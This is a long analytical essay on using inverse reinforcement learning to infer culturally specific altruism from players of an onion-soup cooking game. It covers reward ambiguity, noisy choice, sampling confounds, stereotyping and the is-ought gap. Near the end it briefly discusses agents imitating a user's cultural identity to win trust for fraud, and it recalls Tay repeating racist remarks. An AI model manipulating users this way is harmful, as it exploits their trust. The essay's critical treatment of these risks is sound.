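A proper test would have people play the donation game, preferably for real money, and compare their choices with predictions fixed beforehand. The simplest measure is whether Latino participants donate more than White participants. The kitchen difference was 0.40 standard deviations, according to the preprint. By the usual formula, about 100 new players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large in the donation game. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 400 per group.

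Comparing only the order of the groups would be a weak test, as it was for the sharing ratio. The agents can also be used to predict how often each group should give at each pair of balances, and these predictions would be easier to prove wrong. Testing them against people's choices would require a partly random choice rule, like the one in maximum-entropy IRL, because a single unexpected donation would refute a model that always chooses the highest-value action.

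The same people should also play the onion-soup game, half before the donation game and half after. The researchers could then see whether people who shared more onions also donated more money. This matters because group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in the onion-soup game. If individual sharing did not predict donations, the weight learned from that game would be a poor measure of general altruism, even if the group averages were in the expected order.

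Finally, predictions from the learned weights should be compared with simpler ones, such as giving both groups the same weight or applying each group's rate of sharing in the kitchen to the donation game without IRL. The learned weights of 0.27 and 0.08 differ by a factor of 3.4, while the groups' sharing in the kitchen differed by a factor of 1.7. These factors need not match, because a weight is not a rate of giving, but only data from the donation game could show whether the agents differ more than the groups do.

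## Telling altruism apart from other motives

The prediction that Latino players would donate more than White players depends on why people shared onions. Players who wanted the other cook to do well might also help somebody who had run out of money, but players who shared because the other cook kept calling for help might not, since nobody calls for help in the donation problem. Both kinds of player put onions on the bridge, so the recordings look the same whichever motive they had.

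### Many rewards for one behaviour

Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even if people never made mistakes, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is Ng and Russell's reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli call all the rewards that fit a given behaviour its feasible set.

Some rewards in this set differ only trivially. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. But Ng, Harada and Russell described a less innocent change in 1999, called potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward like this:

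new reward = r(s, a) + γ × φ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a long run the added terms cancel, except for a starting amount that the agent's choices cannot affect, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This example uses the RL agent that earned 10 points per soup, with two onions per soup and γ = 0.9. The half-full pot has a potential of −20, and the empty pot has a potential of 0.

| Pot | Action | Original reward | New reward |
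|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Cook | 0 | −18 |
| Empty | Share | 0 | 0 |
| Half full | Cook | 10 | 30 |
| Half full | Share | 0 | 2 |

An agent trained on either reward cooks every onion, but someone who read only the last row of the new reward would think the agent enjoys sharing. The difference in Q value between cooking and sharing is also the same under both rewards, so even an agent that chose partly at random would behave the same way under either. It is therefore risky to infer values directly from a learned reward, as Oliveira and colleagues do when they compare 0.27 with 0.08.

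### Carelessness that looks like generosity

People make mistakes, which adds a second unknown, the rationality parameter. The choice rule multiplies this parameter by d, the reward for sharing minus the reward for cooking, so an observer can infer only their product from behaviour.

When Group B is attentive, its rationality parameter is 1 and its d is −2.20, so it gives away 10% of its onions. Suppose its cooks play with the television on and their parameter falls to 0.63. They care about the other cook as much as before, but they choose less consistently, so they give away 20%.

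| | d | Rationality parameter | Onions shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, attentive | −2.20 | 1 | 10% |
| Group B, careless | −2.20 | 0.63 | 20% |
| What an observer infers if he assumes a parameter of 1 | −1.39 | 1 | 20% |

The observer's −1.39 equals Group A's value, so he would conclude that Group B had become as altruistic as Group A, even though only the television had changed.

Carelessness pushes choices towards an even split, so it can also make people look selfish. A group that gives away 90% of its onions when attentive would give away 80% with a parameter of 0.63. Players in the onion-soup game left 16% of their onions on the bridge, so carelessness would probably make them look generous instead. The effect may be smaller than in this example, because a distracted player in a real game can also waste time in ways unrelated to the bridge.

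A different kind of inattention can make an altruistic person look indifferent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own rationality parameter, which represents how much care the demonstrator takes over it. A cook who would gladly help her neighbour, but is too busy to notice that he has no onions, takes almost no care over that feature, so she behaves just like a cook who notices and doesn't mind.

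### A preference for simple explanations

A program might try to learn people's mistakes along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined the limits of this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. They also gave the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

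Even so, any reward can fit the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. An observer that assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever policy it adopts.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, three useless explanations do very well:

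- The person wants nothing, and the planner carries out the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing whatever they in fact do, and fails every time.

These three explanations do well because a program can build each of them from any explanation that fits the behaviour. The program applies that explanation's planner to its reward, which yields the behaviour, and then needs only a few more lines to turn the behaviour into one of the three. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

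Reversing both the reward and the planner creates a more worrying case. In the kitchen, a d of −2.20 with a rationality parameter of 1 means the cook shares 10% of her onions. So does a d of +2.20 with a parameter of −1, which describes a cook who strongly prefers to give onions away but usually does the opposite. The two descriptions are almost equally long, but a robot that tried to satisfy the second cook would give away all her onions.

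Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language in which the conversions are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the useless ones. One of their arguments is that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

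Another argument is that people disagree about what is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If communities differ on which behaviour reflects a value and which is a mistake, a program that uses its researchers' standard to learn a community's values may attribute values to that community that its members would not recognise.

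The conjecture can be disputed. A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, particularly if brains contain something like goals and planning. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would rule them out.

The argument also seems to prove too much. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, but physicists don't give up on simplicity for that reason. This objection is fair when applied to the three useless explanations. It helps less with the reversed cook, whose description is at most a few symbols longer than the original's. Which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language.

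In practice, researchers do not rely on simplicity alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not think they should. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. To agree, people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Maximum-entropy IRL makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they value more. This rules out the cook who does the opposite of what she wants, but not the one who is watching television.

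### Other reasons to leave an onion on the bridge

Even a player who is neither careless nor perverse may have shared for reasons other than altruism. The design of the onion-soup game rules out some of these reasons.

| Possible reason | Does the design rule it out? | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Earning more money | Yes, because the fee was fixed | None needed |
| Repaying an earlier gift | Yes in Round 1, before the bot could give anything | None needed |
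| Getting an onion back later | Only partly | Tell players that their partner will change after every round |
| Doing what the other cook asks | No | Silence the bot for half the players |
| Curiosity about the bridge | No | Add a practice round with the bridge |
| Indifference to the score | No | Pay for each soup |

The Round 3 results are evidence against the idea that players shared onions in order to get some back. Players whose bot had given them nothing in Round 2 had little reason to expect anything from it, yet they shared about as much as they had at the start. Getting an onion back would also have helped little in Round 1, when players had their own supply close to the stove, although it would have mattered more to players who expected to change sides.

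The same result counts against curiosity as the motive. The agents learned only from Round 1, when the game was newest. If players had mainly wanted to see what happened to an onion on the bridge, their interest should have faded by Round 3. It may have faded while having just experienced the long walk made them more sympathetic, but the two effects would have had to cancel out by chance.

The bot's requests are a stronger alternative explanation to altruism, because it called for help in both rounds. Some people find it hard to refuse a request even when they don't much care what happens to the person asking. Such players would share onions only with a neighbour who asked for help. Toddlers responded strongly to a man who reached for his fruit, so the calls probably had some effect on adults.

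The fixed fee also meant that players who didn't care how many soups they delivered gave up nothing they valued when they shared. Their sharing met the definition of altruistic behaviour only because the researchers counted lost points as a sacrifice. An agent that learned this indifference from them might share points freely but be unwilling to share money.

Another motive could explain why Latino participants shared more only if its strength differed between the two groups. Willingness to grant requests could easily vary with cultural background, and so could interest in the score of an unpaid video game, so either could have contributed to the gap between 0.27 and 0.08. If willingness to grant requests was responsible, the learned difference might still reflect a cultural value, such as responsiveness to other people, but this value would not carry over to a task in which nobody asks for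 anything.

### Changing the partner

Silencing the bot would test one motive at a time. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, the study with simulated chefs mentioned earlier, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis of the University of Neuchâtel propose a more general method in which they observe the same agent with different partners.

In their model, each agent has private rewards, which it would pursue if it cared about nobody else, and an altruism level λ:

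agent's reward = its private reward + λ × (average private reward of the others)

An agent with a λ of 0 ignores the others, and one with a λ of 1 gives their welfare as much weight as its own. An agent with a negative λ prefers the others to do badly.

With only one partner, λ is hard to separate from private tastes. A cook who shares onions may care about her partner, or she may simply like walking to the bridge. Suppose she shares 20% of her onions with a partner to whom an onion is worth 1 unit, and 10% with a partner who has no use for onions. If her rationality parameter is 1, then:

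−1.39 = private taste + λ × 1

−2.20 = private taste + λ × 0

Her private taste for sharing is therefore −2.20, and λ is 0.81. If she had shared equally often with both partners, λ would have been 0, no matter how often she shared.

This calculation takes the partners' tastes as given, but Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover these too. For a game with n players, watching n + 1 agents, each in two different groups, is enough. In a two-player kitchen, the observer could watch three cooks work in all three possible pairs. The observer can then determine every λ exactly, and every private reward up to an added constant.

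The proof assumes that the agents know one another's private rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards everybody, and that all have the same rationality parameter. It also assumes that their behaviour has settled into an equilibrium in which each agent uses the partly random choice rule to respond to the others. Finally, changing the group must change the consequences of an agent's actions enough to make the equations independent. Villin and Dimitrakakis call this the rank condition and admit that it is hard to check in practice.

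They tested two inference methods. One scores rewards directly by how well the resulting equilibrium explains the recordings. The other first estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly stable, so it doesn't need the agents to be in perfect equilibrium. The first tests used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and a pool of four agents. Later tests used a kitchen where two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef privately valued cooking, one valued delivering soup, and one valued both. In each test, the total number of recordings was the same whether they came from one group or several.

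| Squared error (random guessing = 1) | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism in random games, scoring rewards directly | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Altruism in random games, estimating policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism in the kitchen, estimating policies first | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Private rewards in the kitchen, estimating policies first | 0.016 | 0.225 |

Using several groups helped in every case, although the direct method was already fairly accurate with one. The direct method was slower, taking 6,200 seconds per random game compared with 384 for the other method. The recorded chefs were all selfish or slightly hostile, but AI partners built from the rewards inferred with several groups still helped a chef almost as much as partners that knew the true rewards.

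The altruism error in the kitchen is less impressive than it looks, because the program considered levels from −5 to 5, whereas the chefs' true levels all lay between −0.25 and 0. If random guessing means picking any level in the wider range, an error of 0.008 means the program's estimates were typically off by about 0.26. With errors of that size, the program could distinguish a mildly hostile chef from a devoted one, but not these three chefs from one another.

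All the agents in these experiments were simulated and followed the choice rule that the theory assumes. Nobody has shown that the method works on people, who may be kinder to some partners than to others, as the Maasai herders were. Pairing a careless player with an attentive one would also break the condition that everyone has the same rationality parameter.

Still, a version of the onion-soup game with several partners would be easy to run, because the partners are bots. Each participant could play next to one bot that badly needs onions and another that lets them pile up on the bridge. A participant who stopped sharing with the second bot would probably care whether the gift was useful, while one who carried on would more likely be following a habit or enjoying the walk.

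### A second kitchen

Changing the kitchen can help in the same way, and can even reveal carelessness. Suppose the observer moves the bridge as in the earlier example while Group B is still watching television. The step cost is again known to be 0.2 units, and the move raises d by 1.2.

The cooks' true d rises from −2.20 to −1.00, and with a rationality parameter of 0.63 they now share 35% of their onions. The observer expected 45% because he had mistaken them for an attentive group with a d of −1.39. He can tell from the lower figure that he was wrong, and he can also work out the correct parameter. The logarithm of the odds of sharing rose by 0.76, from −1.39 to −0.63, but with a parameter of 1 it would have risen by 1.2. Dividing 0.76 by 1.2 gives 0.63.

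This works because carelessness is a single number here and is the same in both kitchens. The observer also needs to know the step cost. If the planner could be anything, as Armstrong and Mindermann allow, no number of kitchens would be enough, since a planner that reverses every reward would do so in all of them.

Researchers can often observe only one environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car buyers' preferences under that tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. With so little variation in the data, predictions like these rely heavily on the assumed model of how people choose.

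### Averaging over the possibilities

Another approach is to accept that many rewards fit the observed behaviour and look for a policy that does reasonably well across them. According to Lazzati and Metelli, many IRL methods effectively pick one compatible reward, which may be the wrong one. More cautious methods plan for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to optimise average performance across the compatible rewards, and they show that an agent can do this by planning with the average of those rewards.

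Averaging over an unknown quantity requires choosing a range and weights, and that choice can change the prediction. In the kitchen with the moved bridge, Group A's sharing depended on the unknown cost of a step. If every cost from 0 to 0.4 is equally likely, the average is 0.2 and the predicted rate of sharing is 45%. If the range is 0 to 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the predicted rate is 73%.

Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which seems neutral, makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed. They therefore choose weights that do not favour any policy in advance. This is sensible when nothing is known about the agent, but researchers who study people usually know something beforehand, such as that a cook is more likely to give away a few onions than all of them.

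Their method also assumes that the link between rewards and behaviour is known, so it would not detect the television. If half the rewards compatible with the behaviour describe an altruist and half describe someone who can't refuse a request, their average may be safe to act on even though it doesn't correctly describe anyone's motives.

### Asking for another demonstration

The most direct remedy is to ask the person giving the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues consider a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A person guides the arm and keeps the cup upright, but the distance to a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or keeping the cup upright may have taken all their attention.

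Their program treats large variation in a feature as a sign that the demonstrator may have neglected it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names a remaining feature it is uncertain about and prompts the demonstrator for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from these, it assumes the demonstrator was careful about the named feature and less careful about the others.

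Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a normalised scale, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

The improvement also depended on the special weighting that the program gave the explained demonstrations. Without that weighting, quality fell by 0.017, much as in the other conditions. When the program used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. So the robot may have gained mainly from knowing what people had paid attention to. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the explanation always named the right feature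 and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered.

Asking about altruism would be more likely to change how players behave. A request to think about the laptop is unlikely to change how much they value laptops, but a request to think about the other cook is a hint that they should be generous. Players who took the hint would give away more onions than usual, and the program would learn how they behave when somebody is checking. That might be a fair guide to their injunctive norms, but a poor guide to why they shared the first time.

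## Whom the players can stand for

Even if the program had worked out exactly why each of the 300 players shared or kept their onions, a company that wanted to tune an AI system for Latino or White Americans would still have to infer what millions of people value from how these players acted in a one-minute game. It would then have to decide what the system should do given those values.

### Who played

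Oliveira and colleagues recruited 203 of the players through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments, and the other 97 through two similar services. They paid 2 dollars for about ten minutes, or 12 dollars an hour, which attracts people who have a computer and some spare time and who find that amount worthwhile. Half of the players were 28 or younger, so few were old enough to be grandparents, who do much to pass on values in many families.

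The group labels are broad. "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there, so it could include both a nurse who arrived from Guatemala last year and a Texan whose great-grandparents came from Mexico. Players chose their own labels, which avoids assigning them a culture from outside, but people who chose the same label may not share many practices. All the players lived in the United States, so their behaviour is poor evidence about people in Guatemala or Mexico, where a company that followed Rao's suggestion might well want to deploy a culturally tuned model.

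The two samples differed in more than cultural background:

| | Latino players | White players |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 110 | 190 |
| Women | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| Average age | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Politically left | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| Politically centre | 20.9% | 41.1% |
| Politically right | 24.5% | 16.3% |

The political differences probably did little harm to the training data, because the agents learned from Round 1 and the researchers report a link between politics and sharing only in Round 3. In that round, left-leaning players whom the bot had helped shared more than centrists whom it had helped.

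### What the gender mix could explain

Gender is a bigger problem, because men already shared more than women in Round 1. The proportion of men was 26.1 percentage points higher in the Latino sample. Multiplying that figure by the difference between men's and women's sharing gives a rough estimate of how much of the cultural gap, 0.10 onions per soup, came from the gender mix alone.

Oliveira and colleagues describe the size of the gender effect in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that men were about 10% more altruistic, which might mean 0.10 onions per soup, but also that the gender effect was twice the cultural one, which would make it 0.20.

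| How much more men shared | Gap due to the gender mix | Part of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 onions per soup | 0.026 | About a quarter |
| 0.20 onions per soup | 0.052 | About a half |

This is an illustration, not a re-analysis, and it assumes that men shared more than women by the same amount in both groups. Men might instead have shared 10% more than women's own average, and the gender mix would then explain only about 4% of the gap. But a gender difference that small could not be twice the cultural difference.

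Some cultural difference remains on every reading, which fits the researchers' finding that Latino players still shared significantly more after adjustment for gender, age and politics. The researchers don't give the size of the adjusted difference, though, and they trained the agents on unadjusted recordings, so the "White" agent was trained largely on White women. With equal numbers of men and women, roughly as in the population, the White average would have been about 0.17 or 0.20 instead of 0.14, while the Latino average would hardly have changed.

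The program could correct for this by counting each White man's recordings 2.2 times and each White woman's 0.66 times, which would give both groups the same gender mix. But the White results would be less precise, because they would depend heavily on 42 men. The 190 White players would provide only about as much information as 136 equally weighted ones.

Balancing the samples by gender would not balance them on anything else, including experience with video games. Experienced players waste fewer seconds on the controls, so they lose less by giving away an onion. If the men in this sample had more practice, the "gender effect" may have little to do with altruism. A difference in practice between Latino and White players could likewise be mistaken for a difference in values.

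### From the average to the member

Even a perfectly balanced sample would describe a group better than it described the people in it. Going by the averages and standard deviations that Oliveira and colleagues report for Round 1, the cultural gap was about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the chance that a random Latino player shares more than a random White player would be:

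Φ(0.4 / √2) ≈ 0.61

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. In the other 39% of pairs, the White player would be more generous.

The bell curve is a crude fit, because one with the White group's average and spread would imply that a quarter of White players shared a negative number of onions. Many people probably shared none, so ties would be common, and the true chance that the Latino player shares more could be noticeably lower than 61%.

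Knowing somebody's group therefore reduces the typical error in guessing how much they will share by only about 2%. Yet the two agents' weights on the other cook having an onion, 0.27 and 0.08, differ by a factor of more than three. An assistant that chose the weight by its user's ethnicity would be stereotyping. About four times in ten, it would also be wrong about which of two users from different groups shares more.

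Joseph writes that the altruistic responses were "far more pronounced" among Latino players, and that children raised in Latino American culture showed "an extraordinary amount" of generosity. These descriptions are stereotypes, even though they are flattering, and the fruit experiment included only six infants whose parents described them as Hispanic or Latino. If software that advised people on salaries or divorce settlements took such descriptions at face value, it might assume that a Latina client was happy to leave more for the other side, which would cost her money.

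A program can also use what it has learned about a group in gentler ways. Joseph gives the example of teachers in Seattle and in East Asia who ask an AI system how to get on better with their students. The answers should perhaps differ, because students in the two places expect different things of a teacher. A system could explain what students in Seoul commonly expect and leave the teacher to judge whether her own students do. When groups overlap as much as they did in the onion game, knowing someone's group justifies at most a first guess that the user can easily overrule.

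The program pooled all the onion-carrying sequences of a group, so the average it learned also gives more weight to players who carried more onions. Players differed a lot in how busy they were. Over the three rounds, half of them delivered a soup or gave help more than ten times, while a tenth did so fewer than four times. Suppose a fast player carries 15 onions and shares one, and a slow player carries five and shares two. Their individual rates are 7% and 40%, which average 23%, but pooling their onions gives three shared out of 20, or 15%. Someone who spent the whole minute ferrying onions to the bridge would count for several ordinary players. An easy fix would be to divide each sequence's weight by the number of sequences from that player. This still would not show whether one reward function suits everybody in the group, which could be studied with methods that look for several value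 systems in the same data.

### Conduct and approval

Economists infer what people want from their choices and call the results revealed preferences. IRL works in the same tradition. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, discusses the benefits and limits of using such preferences to guide a machine. They can be inferred without asking anyone, and a machine that tracks them can avoid doing things that nobody wants. But they cover only the choices people actually face, so they provide little information about emergencies, where getting the values right may matter most. People also choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are malicious.

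People's choices depend on their circumstances as well as their values. In the kitchen example solved by hand, Group A shared 20% of its onions. If its employer began to pay by the soup, and this lowered the reward for sharing relative to cooking by 0.81, the same cooks would share 10%. An observer who didn't know about the pay would infer that they had Group B's values. Everyone in the onion game received the same fee, so a difference in pay cannot explain the gap between the groups. Recordings of ordinary life would not rule out such explanations, because cultural groups often differ in income, working hours and job security.

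Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Cooks who have always worked in the far kitchen, and whose calls for help nobody has ever answered, might eventually stop calling. A program that then watched them would infer a reward function that places little value on help, and an agent trained on it would leave them without help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with human values, partly for this reason. It also gives the everyday example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

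Even free and well-informed choices show the descriptive norm (what people do), not the injunctive norm (what they think people should do). The players kept 84% of the onions they carried, but nobody asked them whether withholding an onion from a struggling cook was acceptable, or how many a decent person would give. Latino and White players might have given identical answers and differed only in how often they acted on them. In that case, the agent trained on White players, with its weight of 0.08, would have learned a level of generosity that White users consider stingy.

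One way to find out why players acted as they did is to ask them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else, so researchers can ask people about choices they made according to their values and study which criteria they used. A player who had left an onion on the bridge might say that she was considering who had the longer walk, or that she wanted the exclamation mark to go away. Only the first answer expresses anything like fairness. People do make their motives sound better afterwards, so the answers would need checking against behaviour, but the onion-soup recordings don't include players' reasons to compare with what they did.

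### Who sets the filter

Common practice can include prejudice, so Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering out conduct that is discriminatory or that breaks "the law or principles regulating the conduct of the society" in which the agent operates.

Even a standard as clear as "do not discriminate" leaves a lot to decide. Suppose the cooks in some town leave 20% of their onions for neighbours from their own ethnic group and 5% for everybody else. If the designers remove ethnicity from the list of features and the two kinds of neighbour are equally common, the program infers a sharing rate of 12.5% for all, although no cook in the town shares at that rate. The designers could also have raised everyone to 20% or lowered everyone to 5%. All three rules treat neighbours equally, and the recordings give no reason to prefer one. If neighbours from other groups mostly work in kitchens with a longer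 walk, the program may still learn to share less with them based on the length of the walk.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, raise a similar problem about a model built on the Moral Machine, the website that collected millions of judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. The scenarios did not mention race, and they point out that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice. The model describes people's values poorly because it omits real prejudice, and it is also poor ethics because nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain.

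The standard could come from the community or from outside it. A community's own laws and principles are public, and its members can often change them. But they would allow any discrimination that the community approves of, and some societies have practised and condoned slavery. An outside standard, such as a list of human rights, would rule out more discrimination, but it would also bring back the universal values that Rao does not want to hard-code. Most people who favour culturally attuned AI would presumably accept some universal minimum and disagree about how much it should include. That position is sensible, but an AI built this way would differ only in degree from one with hand-written values.

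Some researchers would build the standard into the learning itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several such attempts. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue against relying on IRL alone to give machines values and would combine it with norms that people state in advance. Kasenberg and Scheutz express norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, such as "whenever the other cook has called, leave the next onion on the bridge". Their program weights a set of norms so that an agent following them as well as possible would behave much like the people recorded.

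A rule in that form is far easier to read and dispute than a network with 4,000 weights. But a weight fitted to behaviour still reflects how closely people followed the rule, not how closely they should have. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to adding stated rules as constraints. Something must still decide the choices that the constraints leave open, and if that is a set of norms learned from observation, the same problem recurs on a smaller scale.

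### From "is" to "ought"

The difficulty is an old one in philosophy. No valid argument leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Kim and colleagues call the attempt the naturalistic fallacy and give the example of inferring from "few people are honest" that dishonesty is ethical. Applied to the onion game, the argument would run:

- Latino players gave away more onions than White players.
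- Therefore, an AI system that serves Latino users ought to give away more than one that serves White users.

The argument needs another premise, perhaps that a machine ought to act as the people it serves act. Kim and colleagues consider this unacceptable on its face. They cite research in which most people cheated a little, and the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from conversation. Microsoft withdrew Tay when it began to repeat users' racist and misogynistic remarks. Trainers can shield a machine from bad examples, but then its norms come from the trainers' principles, which they ought to state and defend.

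Gabriel reaches much the same conclusion about IRL. He argues that designers still have to choose moral principles when they decide whose behaviour to include, even though the method seems to spare them that choice. They must decide, for example, whether to include everybody or leave out people who are manifestly unethical. Oliveira and colleagues included everyone who passed the tutorial and fell into one of the two groups. That is unobjectionable for a cooking game, but it would be harder to defend for a machine that learned how landlords choose tenants.

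Observed behaviour can still be relevant to what a machine should do. Kim and colleagues also discuss a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. The wheelchair should keep right mainly because everybody else does, and the only further premise needed is that it shouldn't get in people's way. Kim and colleagues warn that the same wheelchair would learn to jostle on a crowded street in New York, but the fact that jostling is common there doesn't make it right.

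Many customs that travellers get wrong, such as how to queue or greet a stranger, are like keeping right. A machine could learn them by watching, with little philosophical risk. Discrimination is like jostling. Altruism seems to fall between the two. How much a stranger may expect depends partly on local custom, and giving far more or less than usual can cause embarrassment. But the need for help doesn't depend on custom, so a cook who has run out of onions needs one just as much in a town where nobody shares.

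Gabriel sees a case for respecting a community's morality even if there are no objective moral facts. Shared ideals help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable, so it may be prudent for AI to fit in with them. His argument concerns what members of a community believe to be good or bad, so it would support learning from praise, complaints and stated principles at least as strongly as learning from behaviour such as leaving an onion on the bridge.

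### Giving away somebody else's onions

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat people's choices and ratings as information about what matters, not as the target a machine should satisfy. They argue that the machine should instead meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

A player who left an onion on the bridge gave up her own points, but a kitchen robot that did the same would give up its owner's. Members of a generous community may admire the player and still be furious with the robot, just as people admire a bank clerk who gives to charity but expect him not to give from their accounts. This difference doesn't appear in the donation problem because the agent there has its own money. Anyone who wanted to use the learned weight in a real assistant would first have to decide how generous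 the assistant may be with other people's property, and recordings of people being generous with their own property don't show this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also wary of taking a majority's view as the standard. If most of the people who label examples of harmful text don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their labels will not detect it either. One remedy they consider is giving more weight to the people the harm affects most. In the onion game, the person most affected is the cook with the long walk. But the agents learned only from Round 1, in which every participant had the better kitchen and the cook in need was a bot, so the recordings show how much the advantaged players chose to give. All 300 participants worked in the worse kitchen a minute later, and the researchers could have asked them then how much help would have been fair.

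The most obvious problem with negotiation is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that it is easier to agree on a limited set of norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that where people don't agree, a machine could follow norms they would hypothetically agree to. The first answer is persuasive, but the second requires predicting what people would accept. Those predictions would have to come from data about those people, with all the difficulties of sampling and inference that IRL faces.

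*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people must choose the principles together, because otherwise some will impose their views on the rest. This is the right goal, but it leaves open how the roughly 60 million Latino residents of the United States would choose principles together, or whether they would want to do so as a group.

### Surveys and rules have authors too

Much of this criticism would apply to any other way of finding out what a community values. The moral survey of 48 countries also recruited its participants online, and any survey depends on the people who write and translate its questions. A company's written principles are often the work of a small number of employees in one city. Only some people are invited to a negotiation, and those who speak for a community there may be older, richer or more often male than the community as a whole.

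The usual alternative to a carefully chosen sample is not neutral either, since most AI learns from North American and European data, as Meltzoff observes in Joseph's article. Nobody selected those texts to represent the world's values, and the people who wrote them did not know they were demonstrating anything. By comparison, 300 people who agreed to take part and described their own backgrounds are a fairly well-documented source.

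Watching people has some advantages over asking them. Leaving an onion on the bridge took players time, so it is better evidence that they value helping than ticking "I like to help others", which takes none. Observation can include people who would never answer a survey or attend a meeting, and it can continue as a community changes. It can also reveal what a community's leaders would not tell a designer, as when a town's elders report that everyone shares but recordings show that only 10% of onions reach the bridge.

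Kim and colleagues object to IRL but still give observation a permanent role. In their scheme, ethical principles set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation establishes whether it meets them. One of their principles is respect for autonomy. Whether silence at the dinner table means "yes, take the last piece" or "I am too polite to object" is a fact about the diners, and a machine that could not learn such facts would violate their autonomy even if its principles were sound.

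An inferred reward could be useful in the same modest way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that users and administrators periodically check the values of readable features while a system keeps learning. A group of residents could look at the value of 0.08 for "other cook has an onion", learn how it would affect the machine's behaviour, and raise it if they thought it too low. They would then be treating 0.08 as what it is, a description of how some people played, and taking responsibility for the new value.

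### Borrowed trust

Even if an agent learned a community's values accurately and the community approved them, it would still be useful to swindlers. Oliveira and colleagues worry that someone could have an agent imitate a person's cultural identity to win their trust without their noticing, and that software could do this to far more people than a human impostor could.

Their own experiment suggests that it might take little. One minute next to a bot that left them onions, and that they took for a person, led participants to at least double their own giving. The bot followed a fixed script that used no information about anyone's culture. The onions were worth nothing outside the game, so the result is weak evidence of how readily people would part with money, and the researchers did not test whether a bot with familiar manners would have had a stronger effect. But someone planning a fraud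 could use the same order of events, giving people something before asking them for anything.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's manners whether it is attuned to users or manipulating them. Oliveira and colleagues note that culturally attuned AI may attract more users and succeed commercially. This would be partly because people feel at ease with it, and swindlers also try to put people at ease. The researchers call for studies of when cultural mimicry helps people and when it harms them. Telling users that they are dealing with a machine would be an obvious safeguard, although they may warm to it anyway. A stricter test would examine what the agent does with the trust it gains, such as whether it recommends the same loan to two equally creditworthy customers when it imitates the culture of only one.

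## Larger and more varied populations: one reward or several

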